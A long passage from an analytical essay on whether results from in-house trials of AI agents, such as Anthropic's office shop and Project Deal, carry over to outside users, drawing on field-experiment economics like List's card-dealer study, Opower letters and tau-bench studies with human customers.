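The same employees can behave in the opposite way when a colleague is on the other side of the deal. In another office trial, some staff asked the agents bargaining on their behalf to be nice. Being watched by colleagues would tend to reinforce this, because few people want a reputation for driving a hard bargain with coworkers. Insiders therefore have no single bias that an analyst could subtract, since the bias depends on whether the loser is a machine or a colleague.

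How people treat an agent also depends on what they think the situation is. Researchers ran nearly identical economic games in 15 small-scale societies and got very different results. The Orma, a people in Kenya, noticed that a game about paying into a common pot resembled the *harambee*, a local collection for a school or a road, and gave generously. Levitt and List conclude that an experimenter controls the payoffs and the instructions, but not the past experience people bring. Somebody who has spent the week looking for flaws in a language model will probably see the office shop as another model to break.

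### Baseball cards in a side room and on the trading floor

To find out how much of this matters outside the laboratory, researchers need to observe the same kind of people in both settings. List (2005) did this with sports card dealers in *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*. Small differences in condition greatly affect a card's price, and untrained buyers can't see them. A dealer who has accepted a generous offer can therefore hand over a mediocre card, and the buyer may never know.

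List began with a conventional laboratory game in which buyers named a price for an imaginary good and sellers chose its quality. The dealers behaved much as students do in such games, giving higher quality for higher offers. Adding card-trade terms to the game changed little. He then set up a small market in a side room at card shows, where 30 dealers who knew they were in an experiment sold real cards face to face. Each dealer received one offer of $20 for a grade 9 card and one of $65 for a grade 10 card, the top grade. Finally, List sent buyers with the same offers to 50 dealers on the trading floor who did not know they were in an experiment. A professional company graded every card afterwards.

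| | Side room, dealers knew of the experiment | Trading floor, dealers did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade for $20 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Average grade for $65 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Sales in which the dealer claimed a specific grade | 10 of 60 | 53 of 100 |
| Claims that the card lived up to | 10 of 10 | 15 of 53 |

A researcher who had stopped at the side room would have concluded that card dealers never exaggerate.

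List then looked at which dealers had a reputation to protect. He classed dealers as non-local if they rarely attended shows in the area, had no plans to come more often, and owned neither a shop nor an internet business. On the floor, an extra dollar bought about 31 cents' worth of quality from local dealers and about one cent's worth from non-local ones. Non-local dealers claimed a grade in 26 of 30 sales and delivered it in 3 of those, while local dealers claimed one in 27 of 70 sales and delivered it in 12. In the side room, the two groups behaved alike.

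Local dealers may still have been nicer people. List tested this with old tickets to sporting events, which no company graded before June 2003. While buyers could not check a ticket's condition, local and non-local dealers both supplied about the same quality for $10 as for $30. After a company announced in April 2003 that it would start grading tickets, local dealers began to give better tickets for higher offers, but non-local dealers did not. Local dealers' fairness evidently depended on the chance that a customer would find out a ticket's quality and come back.

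On List's evidence, a marketplace of agents tested among colleagues would probably show more honesty than one open to strangers, but only about claims that somebody can check afterwards. Colleagues in an office trial will meet again, and a chat log records who promised what, so they resemble local dealers whose cards are all about to be graded. An anonymous user of a public agent is closer to a dealer passing through town. Before anyone graded tickets, local dealers were no more honest than non-local dealers, falling short of their own claims in 18 of 22 sales compared with 10 of 14. The comparison with colleagues is limited because the dealers were experienced sellers with profits at stake, and the non-local results for cards rest on only 30 sales.

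Behaviour changed little when real dealers replaced students or when cards replaced abstract goods, but it changed a lot when the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. Inviting outsiders to test an agent may therefore achieve less than it seems to if they know they are taking part in a test. The journalists who bankrupted the newsroom shop, for example, were outsiders who knew it was a test.

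### Favouring the interviewer's phone

The psychologist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues participants use to guess a study's purpose, including the instructions, the experimenter's manner and gossip about the experiment. Many participants want the study to succeed and change what they do or say to help it. Some resent the experimenter and try to spoil the result.

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (human–computer interaction), measured how response bias affects the opinions people give about technology. They interviewed 200 students at an elite scientific institute and 250 auto rickshaw drivers, all men in Bangalore. In the first experiment, each man watched the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. The interviewer described one phone as using "my new player" and asked which video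 looked better, or whether they looked the same.

Of the 200 men in this experiment, 103 preferred the interviewer's video, 41 preferred the other one and 56 saw no difference. The ratio of the first group to the second was about 2.5 to 1 overall. It was highest, at 5 to 1 (35 men to 7), when a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator.

In the second experiment, the researchers made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 pixels to 120 × 90 and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer showed no connection with either phone, 4 of 50 drivers and 1 of 50 students preferred the bad video. When the foreign interviewer presented the bad video as her own, 27 of 50 drivers chose it and 19 chose the good one. With a local interviewer, 18 drivers chose the bad video and 29 chose the good one. The choice of interviewer changed which video more drivers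 chose, although 27 against 19 is too close to establish a real preference for the worse video. The study also can't separate the effect of the interviewer's status from the effect of having a second person there to translate.

Company staff are more like the students, who knew technology well and had roughly the same social standing as the interviewers. The bias was smaller among the students. They favoured the interviewer's phone by 25 to 11 with the foreign interviewer and by 24 to 14 with the local one, though the second difference could be chance. Even so, 10 of 50 students chose the visibly worse video when the foreign interviewer called it hers. An employee who rates a colleague's agent also has reasons to be kind that the Bangalore students did not have, such as having to work with the colleague afterwards.

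Asking people to be honest doesn't solve the problem, because the script already asked for honesty. The men also gave detailed reasons. One student who had watched two identical clips praised the frame rate and sharpness of the interviewer's version. Dell and colleagues think many participants sincerely believed what they said, and advise researchers to distance themselves from the product and to collect facts in preference to opinions. Satisfaction scores from an office trial therefore deserve more suspicion than its financial accounts, because customers' liking for the engineers doesn't raise a shop's cash balance.

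An earlier study that Dell and colleagues cite found that people in field trials changed how they used a system partly to give the researchers good data. What counts as good data depends on the trial. Staff who believe the team wants a success story will rephrase a request until the agent gets it right, while those who believe it wants to find weaknesses will try to break the agent. Anthropic regarded its employees' haggling as a kind of red-teaming, and employees who knew this had good reason to think that mischief was useful.

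### Who volunteers, and for how long

Nobody in the office had to use the shop, so its customers were also volunteers. Reviews of psychology experiments describe volunteers as better educated than other people and more eager for approval, and researchers have called them "scientific do-gooders". The evidence from economics is more mixed. Some card dealers refused to take part in List's laboratory experiment. When he later bought cards from them on the trading floor, without their knowing they were being studied, they were somewhat less generous than the dealers who had agreed, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance. In another study, students who took part with their whole class gave away more money than students who had signed up individually, the opposite of what the do-gooder theory predicts. So volunteers differ from other people, but they may not always be nicer.

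Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, explain why volunteering can distort the results of even a well-run experiment. An experiment that randomises among volunteers estimates the treatment's average effect on volunteers. That estimate applies to everyone else only if the treatment would have the same average effect on them, and it often won't, because people tend to sign up for things they expect to benefit from.

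Suppose a fifth of a company's staff volunteer to try an email agent. It saves them 30 minutes a day because their inboxes are full of routine requests, but it would save the rest of the staff 5 minutes. A flawless experiment on the volunteers would measure a saving of 30 minutes, while the average for the whole company would be 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 minutes.

Economists address this with natural field experiments, in which people go about their usual business without knowing they are in a study, as the dealers on the trading floor did. This is harder to arrange for an agent, because hiding from customers that they are dealing with an AI system raises its own problems. However, developers can still compare two versions of an agent if customers know about the agent without knowing which version they have met.

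Results from short experiments may also not hold over time. Laboratory sessions in economics usually last about an hour, and Levitt and List collected evidence that some reactions don't last much longer. Workers who received extra pay as a gift worked considerably harder for the first few hours, but no harder than anyone else over the following days. After a round of pay cuts at American airlines, flight delays became longer and more frequent for a week and then returned to normal. But police officers' performance suffered persistently after arbitrators ruled against them in pay disputes, so a researcher can't assume that every reaction fades.

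In the first weeks of an agent trial, novelty leads people to buy things they don't need, try tricks they have heard about, and forgive mistakes because they find them funny. The office shop and the Stockholm café both went through such a period. The novelty should wear off separately for each person, starting from their first contact with the agent. If a company keeps hiring or opens the trial to a new office, newcomers can therefore keep total activity flat even while each person's interest declines steeply.

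### Camerer's reply

Colin Camerer, an experimental economist, thought that Levitt and List had greatly exaggerated the gap between laboratory and field. In a reply that circulated from 2011, he argued that most experiments are meant to test general theories about how incentives and rules affect behaviour, so they need not resemble any particular setting outside the laboratory. Levitt and List had granted much of this in a footnote. Experimental psychologists had made the same defence against representative design, but it offers little help in forecasting what customers will do.

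According to Kremer (2024), in *Generalizing from Lab Experiments*, Camerer reanalysed List's card data and counted more than 20 studies in which laboratory and field results matched well and 2 in which they did not.

List's own averages lend him some support. Raising the offer from $20 to $65 improved the card by about one grade both in the side room and on the floor. The laboratory therefore gave the right answer about whether paying more gets a better card, at least for dealers as a whole. But a forecast of the grade itself would have been a full step too high, and a forecast of the dealers' honesty would have been useless. Al-Ubaydli and List describe the original position similarly, as the view that laboratories are good at showing the direction of an effect but poor at measuring its exact size. On this reading, the two sides disagree less about the data than about whether direction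 or size matters more.

Later work has been less encouraging for laboratory games. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, had the same people play several games and then observed their behaviour in the field. Choices in the games explained field behaviour poorly. When they pooled their results with earlier comparisons, about 40% of the correlations between laboratory and field behaviour were statistically significant, and the average correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people.

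This doesn't refute Camerer, partly because his claim was about experiments that closely match their field setting, and a dictator game closely matches almost no field setting. The two findings also concern different quantities, since a group can give the same average amount in both places even if different people are generous in each. An agent's overall failure rate depends more on the group's average behaviour than on whether a given engineer is as mischievous at home as at work. The exception is an agent that one determined person can ruin for everyone, as happened in the newsroom, because average behaviour is a poor guide to what the most persistent customer will do.

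A careful office trial can therefore be a reasonable guide to whether a change to an agent helps, if the change works on something staff and strangers have in common. For example, showing the agent what it paid for its stock should prevent it from selling below cost to anybody. The size of an improvement carries over much less well when it depends on how often people ask for favours. There is no formula in the theory for correcting this, because the mechanisms can cancel out or add up. The best a reader can do is look for signs of each mechanism in the trial's records. The entries below are inferred from experiments with people, phones and baseball cards.

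| Mechanism | Likely bias in an agent trial | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Applause for tricks | Too many manipulation failures | More tricks in shared channels than in private messages |
| Courtesy and reputation among colleagues | Too little hard bargaining and dishonesty | People bargain harder when they can't tell who is on the other side |
| Low stakes | Too many pranks, too few serious attempts at gain | Pranks become rarer when people have to spend their own money |
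| Demand characteristics, when staff expect a success story | Ratings too high, errors under-reported | High satisfaction scores beside logs full of repeated requests |
| Demand characteristics, when staff expect a hunt for faults | Too many failures of unusual kinds | Tricks increase after the organisers praise one |
| Self-selection | Often too favourable on ordinary tasks, but can go either way | Results change when a whole team has to take part |
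| Novelty | Early sales and early tricks both too high | Each person's activity falls with time since first use, while the agent stays the same |

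## Does random assignment among colleagues solve the problem?

The office shop's successors are hard to compare because the model, the tools and the customers kept changing at the same time. The usual remedy is to assign people at random to different versions, and Anthropic did this with its own staff in December 2025. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified-ads market in the San Francisco office, where agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them.

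### Sixty-nine colleagues, four markets

Sixty-nine employees volunteered. Each had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the person had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how their agent should bargain. The answers shaped the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals over Slack without consulting anyone.

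Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of the markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know that the models differed, or which market's deals would be carried out. After they had answered a survey about all four markets, Anthropic revealed that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and people met to hand over the goods.

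In the real market, the agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, totaling just over $4,000. In one of these deals, an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

The comparison between models comes mainly from the two mixed markets. In the table, *p* is the chance of a difference at least that large if the two models really did equally well.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | *p* |
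|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median item cost $12, so a difference of two or three dollars matters. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

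### What the coin toss secured

A study has internal validity if the difference it finds between two groups comes from the treatment and not from something else about the groups. Project Deal does well on this because an employee selling a lab-grown ruby was as likely to get Opus as one selling a bag of ping-pong balls, and Anthropic compared each person's results across the two mixed markets. Better goods or sharper instructions therefore can't explain the two extra deals.

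The strength of the other results depends on the standard of proof. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of *p* < 0.005 for novel causal claims. The result for extra deals meets that threshold, but the price differences don't. Still, the price estimates all point in the same direction, and the claim isn't entirely novel, since Anthropic notes that Zhu and colleagues reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiation in 2025.

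The same guidelines list spillovers among the threats to internal validity. Spillovers are common in a market, because an Opus agent that buys the snowboard keeps a Haiku agent from buying it. The four markets produced 782 deals, 186 in the real market and an average of about 199 in the other three. The mixed markets averaged at least as many deals as the real one unless the second all-Opus market had more than 224. Opus therefore seems to have won its users a larger share of the deals without adding many, so giving it to everyone would probably not have given everyone two more deals.

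Whether any of this holds outside the office is a separate condition. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, sets the two conditions side by side:

*T*ᵢ ⊥ (*Y*ᵢ(1), *Y*ᵢ(0)) | *X*ᵢ

*D*ᵢ ⊥ (*Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0)) | *X*ᵢ

Here *Y*ᵢ(1) and *Y*ᵢ(0) are person *i*'s outcomes with and without the treatment, *T* records who gets the treatment, *D* records who is in the study, and *X* stands for measured characteristics such as age or income. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The condition on *T* is that who gets the treatment must be unrelated to their outcomes with or without it, which assigning the treatment by coin toss satisfies. The condition on *D* is that, among people with the same measured characteristics, who is in the study must be unrelated to how much the treatment changes their outcomes.

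In Project Deal, a random draw determined *T*, but *D* depended on whether someone worked for Anthropic in San Francisco, had things to get rid of and liked the idea. Another 600 employees would have made the comparison of models far more precise, but would not have made the participants more like strangers. Allcott's further condition, that every kind of person in the target population could have been in the study, also fails.

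### Would the stronger model still win among strangers?

Random assignment among colleagues probably solves the problem, as long as there is something to bargain over. Opus listed the ruby at $60 and let several buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. That difference does not depend on the buyers being colleagues, but a better haggler would gain nothing in a shop with fixed prices.

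Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), gives the finding some support. Employees in six offices each brought in a book and sent an agent to trade it for one they would like better. Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected the bargaining more than the instructions did. The agents were still Claude acting for Anthropic staff, so the sequel tests the same population with better controls.

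The size of the advantage is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on how far apart the buyer's and seller's limits are. Suppose a seller would accept $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $30. If a strong agent captures 60% of that $20 range for its seller and a weak one captures 45%, the choice of model is worth $3. If the seller's limit is $18 and the buyer's is $22, the same difference in skill is worth 60 cents. Project Deal's design probably made the ranges wide, since the buyers were spending Anthropic's money and many sellers mainly wanted to get rid of things. But the range for a used car could easily be larger in dollars than for anything sold in the office, so it isn't obvious whether the experiment overstates or understates the advantage elsewhere.

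### Would strangers notice a worse agent?

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concluded that people with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice their disadvantage, and worried that the same could happen in real markets.

The evidence that participants didn't notice a difference is weaker than it sounds. On a two-sided scale, a deal that favors the buyer too much and one that favors the seller too much can average out to 4, the fair score, so equal averages don't show that individual deals seemed fair. Participants also ranked their bundles from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus bundle and 11 their Haiku bundle. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the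 result to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate tendency to notice.

Still, strangers might plausibly miss the difference too, at least for one-off goods, since a ten-year-old folding bike with a faulty latch has no list price. The participants were better placed than real customers to spot a bad deal, because the survey showed them the results of all four markets and a real customer sees only one. But they also had reasons to be content that strangers lack, because the money was a gift, the counterparties were coworkers, and the cowboy accent one employee had asked for was funny. Somebody selling a laptop to cover the rent would probably check what similar ones had sold for.

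The finding that 46% would pay for such a service deserves more doubt, partly because nobody had to pay. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey, and if the 46% refers to them, that is about 24 people, or 35% of all participants. Anthropic also joked that it needed volunteers with a "possibly abnormal willingness" to let AI play a large role in their lives.

People recruited online seem to be warier of full delegation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) had 243 of them play bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI model that could advise them, coach them or act for them. Of these participants, 44% liked the adviser best and only 19% preferred the delegate. Yet groups made significantly larger total gains only when they could delegate, because people with an adviser often changed or ignored good suggestions. Project Deal offered only delegation, so employees who wanted to keep control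 of their bargaining had little reason to sign up.

### "Nice and not a haggler"

One participant told Claude that the market would be full of coworkers, so it was important to be thought of as "nice and not a haggler". Another told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic found that sellers who gave aggressive instructions were not significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who did so did not pay less.

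The finding about aggressive instructions is the least likely to hold among strangers, and it is weak even among colleagues. Although the wider experiment was randomised, Anthropic didn't assign the instructions at random. People chose their own, and Claude read the interviews afterwards to judge which instructions were aggressive. Employees who wanted a tough agent may therefore also have had different things to sell.

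The adjustment for asking prices is also a problem. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. The adjustment is right if the aggressive sellers owned better items. But asking a high price is also a way to bargain hard, and in that case the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured. The estimates are also imprecise. Aggressive instructions raised the chance of a sale by an estimated 5.2 percentage points (*p* = 0.43), not far below the 6.6 points for having the stronger model.

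The participants were also colleagues, and concern for reputation discourages hard bargaining, so they probably gave their agents a narrow range of instructions, from friendly to moderately pushy. Anthropic concedes that its market wasn't especially competitive or adversarial, and that agents working for corporations may face very different incentives from volunteers "encouraged with $100". A firm that sells thousands of items through an agent can try a hundred sets of instructions and keep the one that earns the most, whereas an employee selling an old snowboard gets only one interview to instruct the agent.

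Other research is divided. Anthropic notes some tension between its result and that of Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics affected how well their agents did. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that results still vary substantially with the person an agent represents. By contrast, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that extra prompting gave language models no advantage in its trading game. It seems fairly safe to conclude that a better model helps more than a sentence or two about tactics, but Project Deal can't support the much stronger claim that instructions make no difference at all.

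### Eight researchers and a robot dog

In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic also randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, compared with six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks both finished.

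The members of each team worked together, so the experiment has only one independent result per condition. One person who was good with hardware could account for much of the gap between the teams. The organisers also gave the team without Claude a hint about connecting to the robot, which probably made the gap smaller.

The choice of participants probably widened the difference between the teams. All of them used Claude every day, so those in the control team lost a tool they relied on, and they remarked on how strange it felt to work without it. Anthropic expects a narrower difference among people less familiar with AI, because novices with Claude would need time to get used to it and novices without it would not miss it.

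The result was also soon out of date. In *Project Fetch*, a follow-up less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 do the work while a researcher only plugged in the laptop and approved its steps. On the four tasks that both original teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took under 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it.

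### When willing sites go first

Economists have measured how well results from sites that were eager to take part carry over to other sites. The most thorough study, by Allcott, is of a programme run by Opower, an American company that worked with utilities to send households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. By February 2013 the programme had included 111 randomised trials at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households. Nearly every site had a random control group, so the local estimates were sound.

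Allcott used detailed data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101. Two standard methods gave forecasts of about 1.7% and 1.9% of electricity use. The actual average was 1.26%, so the forecasts were between a third and a half too high. Nationally, the error would amount to between $560 million and $920 million worth of electricity in the first year.

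Adjusting for the differences between households didn't help. The later sites had more homes with electric heating, where the letters saved more, so one method of adjustment gave a higher forecast, which was further from the truth. The early sites differed mostly in other ways. Utilities in environmentally minded areas tended to join sooner, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many utilities also started with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, before extending the programme to other households. Allcott calls this site-selection bias, meaning that the places that adopt or test a programme differ from the rest in ways that affect how well it works.

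Opower found its first partners much as the office shops found theirs. Its founders began with personal connections, cold-called other utilities that might be interested, and went ahead with whoever agreed. They approached between 50 and 100 utilities to get ten. In an even earlier academic test, researchers hung similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. The effects were three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites.

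Allcott still found randomising worthwhile. When he estimated savings by comparing consumption before and after the letters, without a control group, the errors were larger than when he borrowed a randomised result from another site. This holds at least for electricity, where the weather alone can hide an effect of 1%.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, found a far bigger drop, but site selection explains less of it. They studied nudges, which are small changes to how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reworded reminder. The average nudge in academic journals raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points. The average was 1.4 points in a set of 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States.

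About 70% of this gap came from selective publication, made worse by small samples. A small trial reaches statistical significance only if its estimate happens to be large, and journals prefer significant results. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. In an earlier working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) reported that whether academics were involved did not explain the gap, but the use of in-person contact instead of letters explained part of it. Most people they asked to forecast the nudge units' results guessed too high, but those who ran nudges for a living were almost perfectly calibrated.

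The third case concerns who runs a programme. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. One group got no extra teacher. Each school in the other two groups got one on the same fixed-term contract, through the charity World Vision in one group and through the Kenyan government in the other. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the World Vision group and by an amount indistinguishable from zero in the government group.

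Differences between the teachers explained little of this. During the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the national teachers' union fought for permanent jobs and union wages. Bold and colleagues think the dispute made teachers on government contracts doubt that keeping their jobs would depend on their performance. Government schools also received fewer monitoring visits, and their teachers waited longer for their pay. Only the pay delays were associated with significantly smaller gains in test scores.

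### How well do letters and schools predict agents?

Agent trials have found their sites in much the same way as Opower did. Laboratories, technology companies and newspapers with an interest in AI were the first to agree, and their staff probably get more out of an agent than most people would. But Opower's bias came entirely from which sites joined and which customers they started with. Households received the letters without signing up, only about 0.6% opted out in the first year, and people generally didn't know they were being studied. In an office trial, staff also volunteer and know about the test, so its errors could well be larger than Opower's.

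The bias could also go the other way, because playful colleagues can make an agent look worse than it is, whereas early Opower sites made the programme look better. Allcott says the bias could be negative even for ordinary programmes, since an innovative organisation may already have so many good schemes that one more adds little. An AI company whose staff already use agents all day might fit that description. So the percentages from electricity or nudge studies can't be used to discount agent results.

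Opower's letters stayed much the same from site to site, so a fall in savings had to come mainly from the customers and their surroundings. An AI agent, however, gets a new model every few months, so a kiosk that opens a year after an office trial may do better than the trial predicted even if its customers are far more difficult. The developer could then wrongly conclude that the choice of testers never mattered.

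Selective publication is the part of the nudge research that applies most directly to office trials. Companies choose which trials to write up, and they are unlikely to choose dull ones. This doesn't necessarily make agents look better than they are, since a trial in which the agent hallucinates that it is wearing a blazer is at least as interesting to read about as one in which it turns a profit.

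The Kenyan result applies to agents only in part, because a developer can copy its software exactly, while a government can't copy a charity's managers. The people around the software are harder to copy. In the office shop, Andon Labs restocked the shelves and colleagues stepped in when the agent was about to break the law. A shopkeeper who licenses the same agent may have nobody to do either. Bold and colleagues could measure this kind of difference because they randomised the organisation in charge as well as the teachers. A developer could do the same by giving one agent to forty shops and randomly choosing whether its own engineers or the shop's staff look after the agent in each shop.

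## How do ordinary users, who are neither friendly nor hostile, change an agent's results?

Most customers of a shop that licenses an agent don't know what information the agent needs. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer identified himself with "Daiki Johnson 80273", said he wasn't sure when the agent asked which order he meant, and needed eight turns to finish. A language model playing the same customer wrote in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns.

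An engineer who built the agent would probably write more like the language model, because the engineer knows that the agent has to find the order before it can do anything else. Indifferent users have little reason to learn this. They leave out details, change their minds, misread answers and give up early, often without telling anyone about the problem. Unlike hostile users, they mean no harm, but an agent can fail them just as badly. There is good evidence on omitted details and unreported faults, but little on changes of mind.

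### People in place of simulated customers

The air purifier task comes from tau-bench, a widely used set of 165 customer-service tests, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets a database, tools for changing it and a list of company rules. A second language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions. At the end, software checks whether the database is in exactly the right state. In 2026 two research teams replaced the simulated customers with people.

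Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Three people attempted each task with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers also ran the agent with 31 language models as customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%. The absolute figures are unreliable because the tests have known faults. Caban cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. But people and models faced the same tasks, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either figure.

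The study may still understate how hard the public is to serve. The researchers kept only conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort. This makes sense in a study that depends on role-play, but it probably removed some of the most careless customers, whom a public agent also has to serve.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on 18 of the retail tasks. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four tasks. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with the American participants, compared with 50.0% when GPT-4o also played the customer.

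The agent's success rate differed more between groups of Americans than between Americans and the simulation. It succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. This gap of 11 percentage points is more than twice the gap between Americans and the simulation, and it remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. An office trial whose staff all speak much the same way could miss the gap between the two American groups.

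The table compares people with GPT-4o as the customer. The figures from Seshadri and colleagues are for American speakers of Standard American English.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Contain polite words such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Contain polite words such as "please" | 19.1% | 39.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
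| Contain a question | 11.6% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Change course | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |

The last row shows that people changed course less than half as often as the model did, contrary to the common view that customers are fickle. But the researchers measured this by counting phrases such as "instead" and "on second thought", which also appear in requests where nobody has changed their mind. The participants were also following a script, so they had little reason to change course. People spending their own money might do so more often.

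Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to see who had caused each failure. They blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Some of the customers' failures come from the role-play. In one task, the order costs more than the $1,131 left on the customer's card. The participant must ask to split the payment, then to cancel the most expensive item, then to switch everything to the cheapest version, and finally to cancel the whole order, moving on each time the agent can't help. Skipping a step fails the test, even though a real customer who did so would just have decided to do something else.

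The study's result on difficulty should also be given less weight. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulations make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. However, they sorted the tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs of each, so the agent had just been unlucky on some of the tasks with no successes. When they reran the simulation with a less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level.

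### No direct comparison of insiders and outsiders

Both studies compare people with simulations, so they provide only indirect evidence about testing by a developer's own staff. No published study seems to have given staff and outside users the same tasks with the same version of an agent. The newsroom trial of Anthropic's shop agent came fairly close, but its outside users were journalists who had agreed to test the agent.

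Like friendly insiders, simulated customers give the agent what it needs and seldom lose patience. If those habits raised the success rate, friendly insiders should raise it too. But no simulated customer in tau-bench tried to make the agent stock tungsten, and employees can be curt when they are in a hurry. The gap of up to 14 points that Zhou and colleagues found therefore can't be used as a correction factor for an office trial.

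A small experiment also suggests that collegial behaviour can help an agent. In *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025), an agent answers questions by contacting simulated members of an organisation who hold different documents. On 100 examples, people replaced one of the simulated members, with instructions to behave as "respectful colleagues". They wrote slightly longer replies than the simulation and asked more clarifying questions, and the agent scored slightly better with them. People are therefore not always harder for an agent to work with than simulations are. Those who played customers did make an agent's job harder, but the agents and tasks were too different to attribute the contrast to the roles alone.

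Some companies probably already have the data to compare an agent's results with employees and with customers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 52.2% of the deployed agents it covers mainly serve internal employees and 40.3% mainly serve external customers. It also found that organisations often keep early releases internal, where mistakes do less harm and a person can step in. A company that later opens the same agent to customers has logs from both groups. It would have to compare similar requests from the two groups, made during a period when the agent didn't change.

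### What users leave unsaid

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of a request affects more recent agents that operate a web browser. They took 74 tasks from existing benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each request as four people might put it, including an expert in the field, a retiree and a manager with a deadline. The agent saw only the rewritten request, but it could ask the simulated user questions.

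Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met an average of 68.9% of the requirements with the benchmarks' own wording and 44.1% with the rewritten requests. They did best on the experts' requests (50.4%) and worst on those of the older users (40.2%). Even requests from people who know the subject well are apparently harder for the models than a benchmark author's. A developer's employee who types in a carefully prepared test case is acting as a benchmark author, however well they know the subject.

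Omitted details alone caused only a small part of this drop. Li and colleagues found that in 17.1% of the runs that scored lower than the original request had, the agent lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. The share was 22.9% for the older users and 6.2% for the experts. In 59.9% of the lower-scoring runs, the agent acted on what the user had asked for but got something wrong. Another 11.2% weren't really failures, because the user had asked to see a draft or approve the result first and the agent rightly stopped, but the checker required a finished job.

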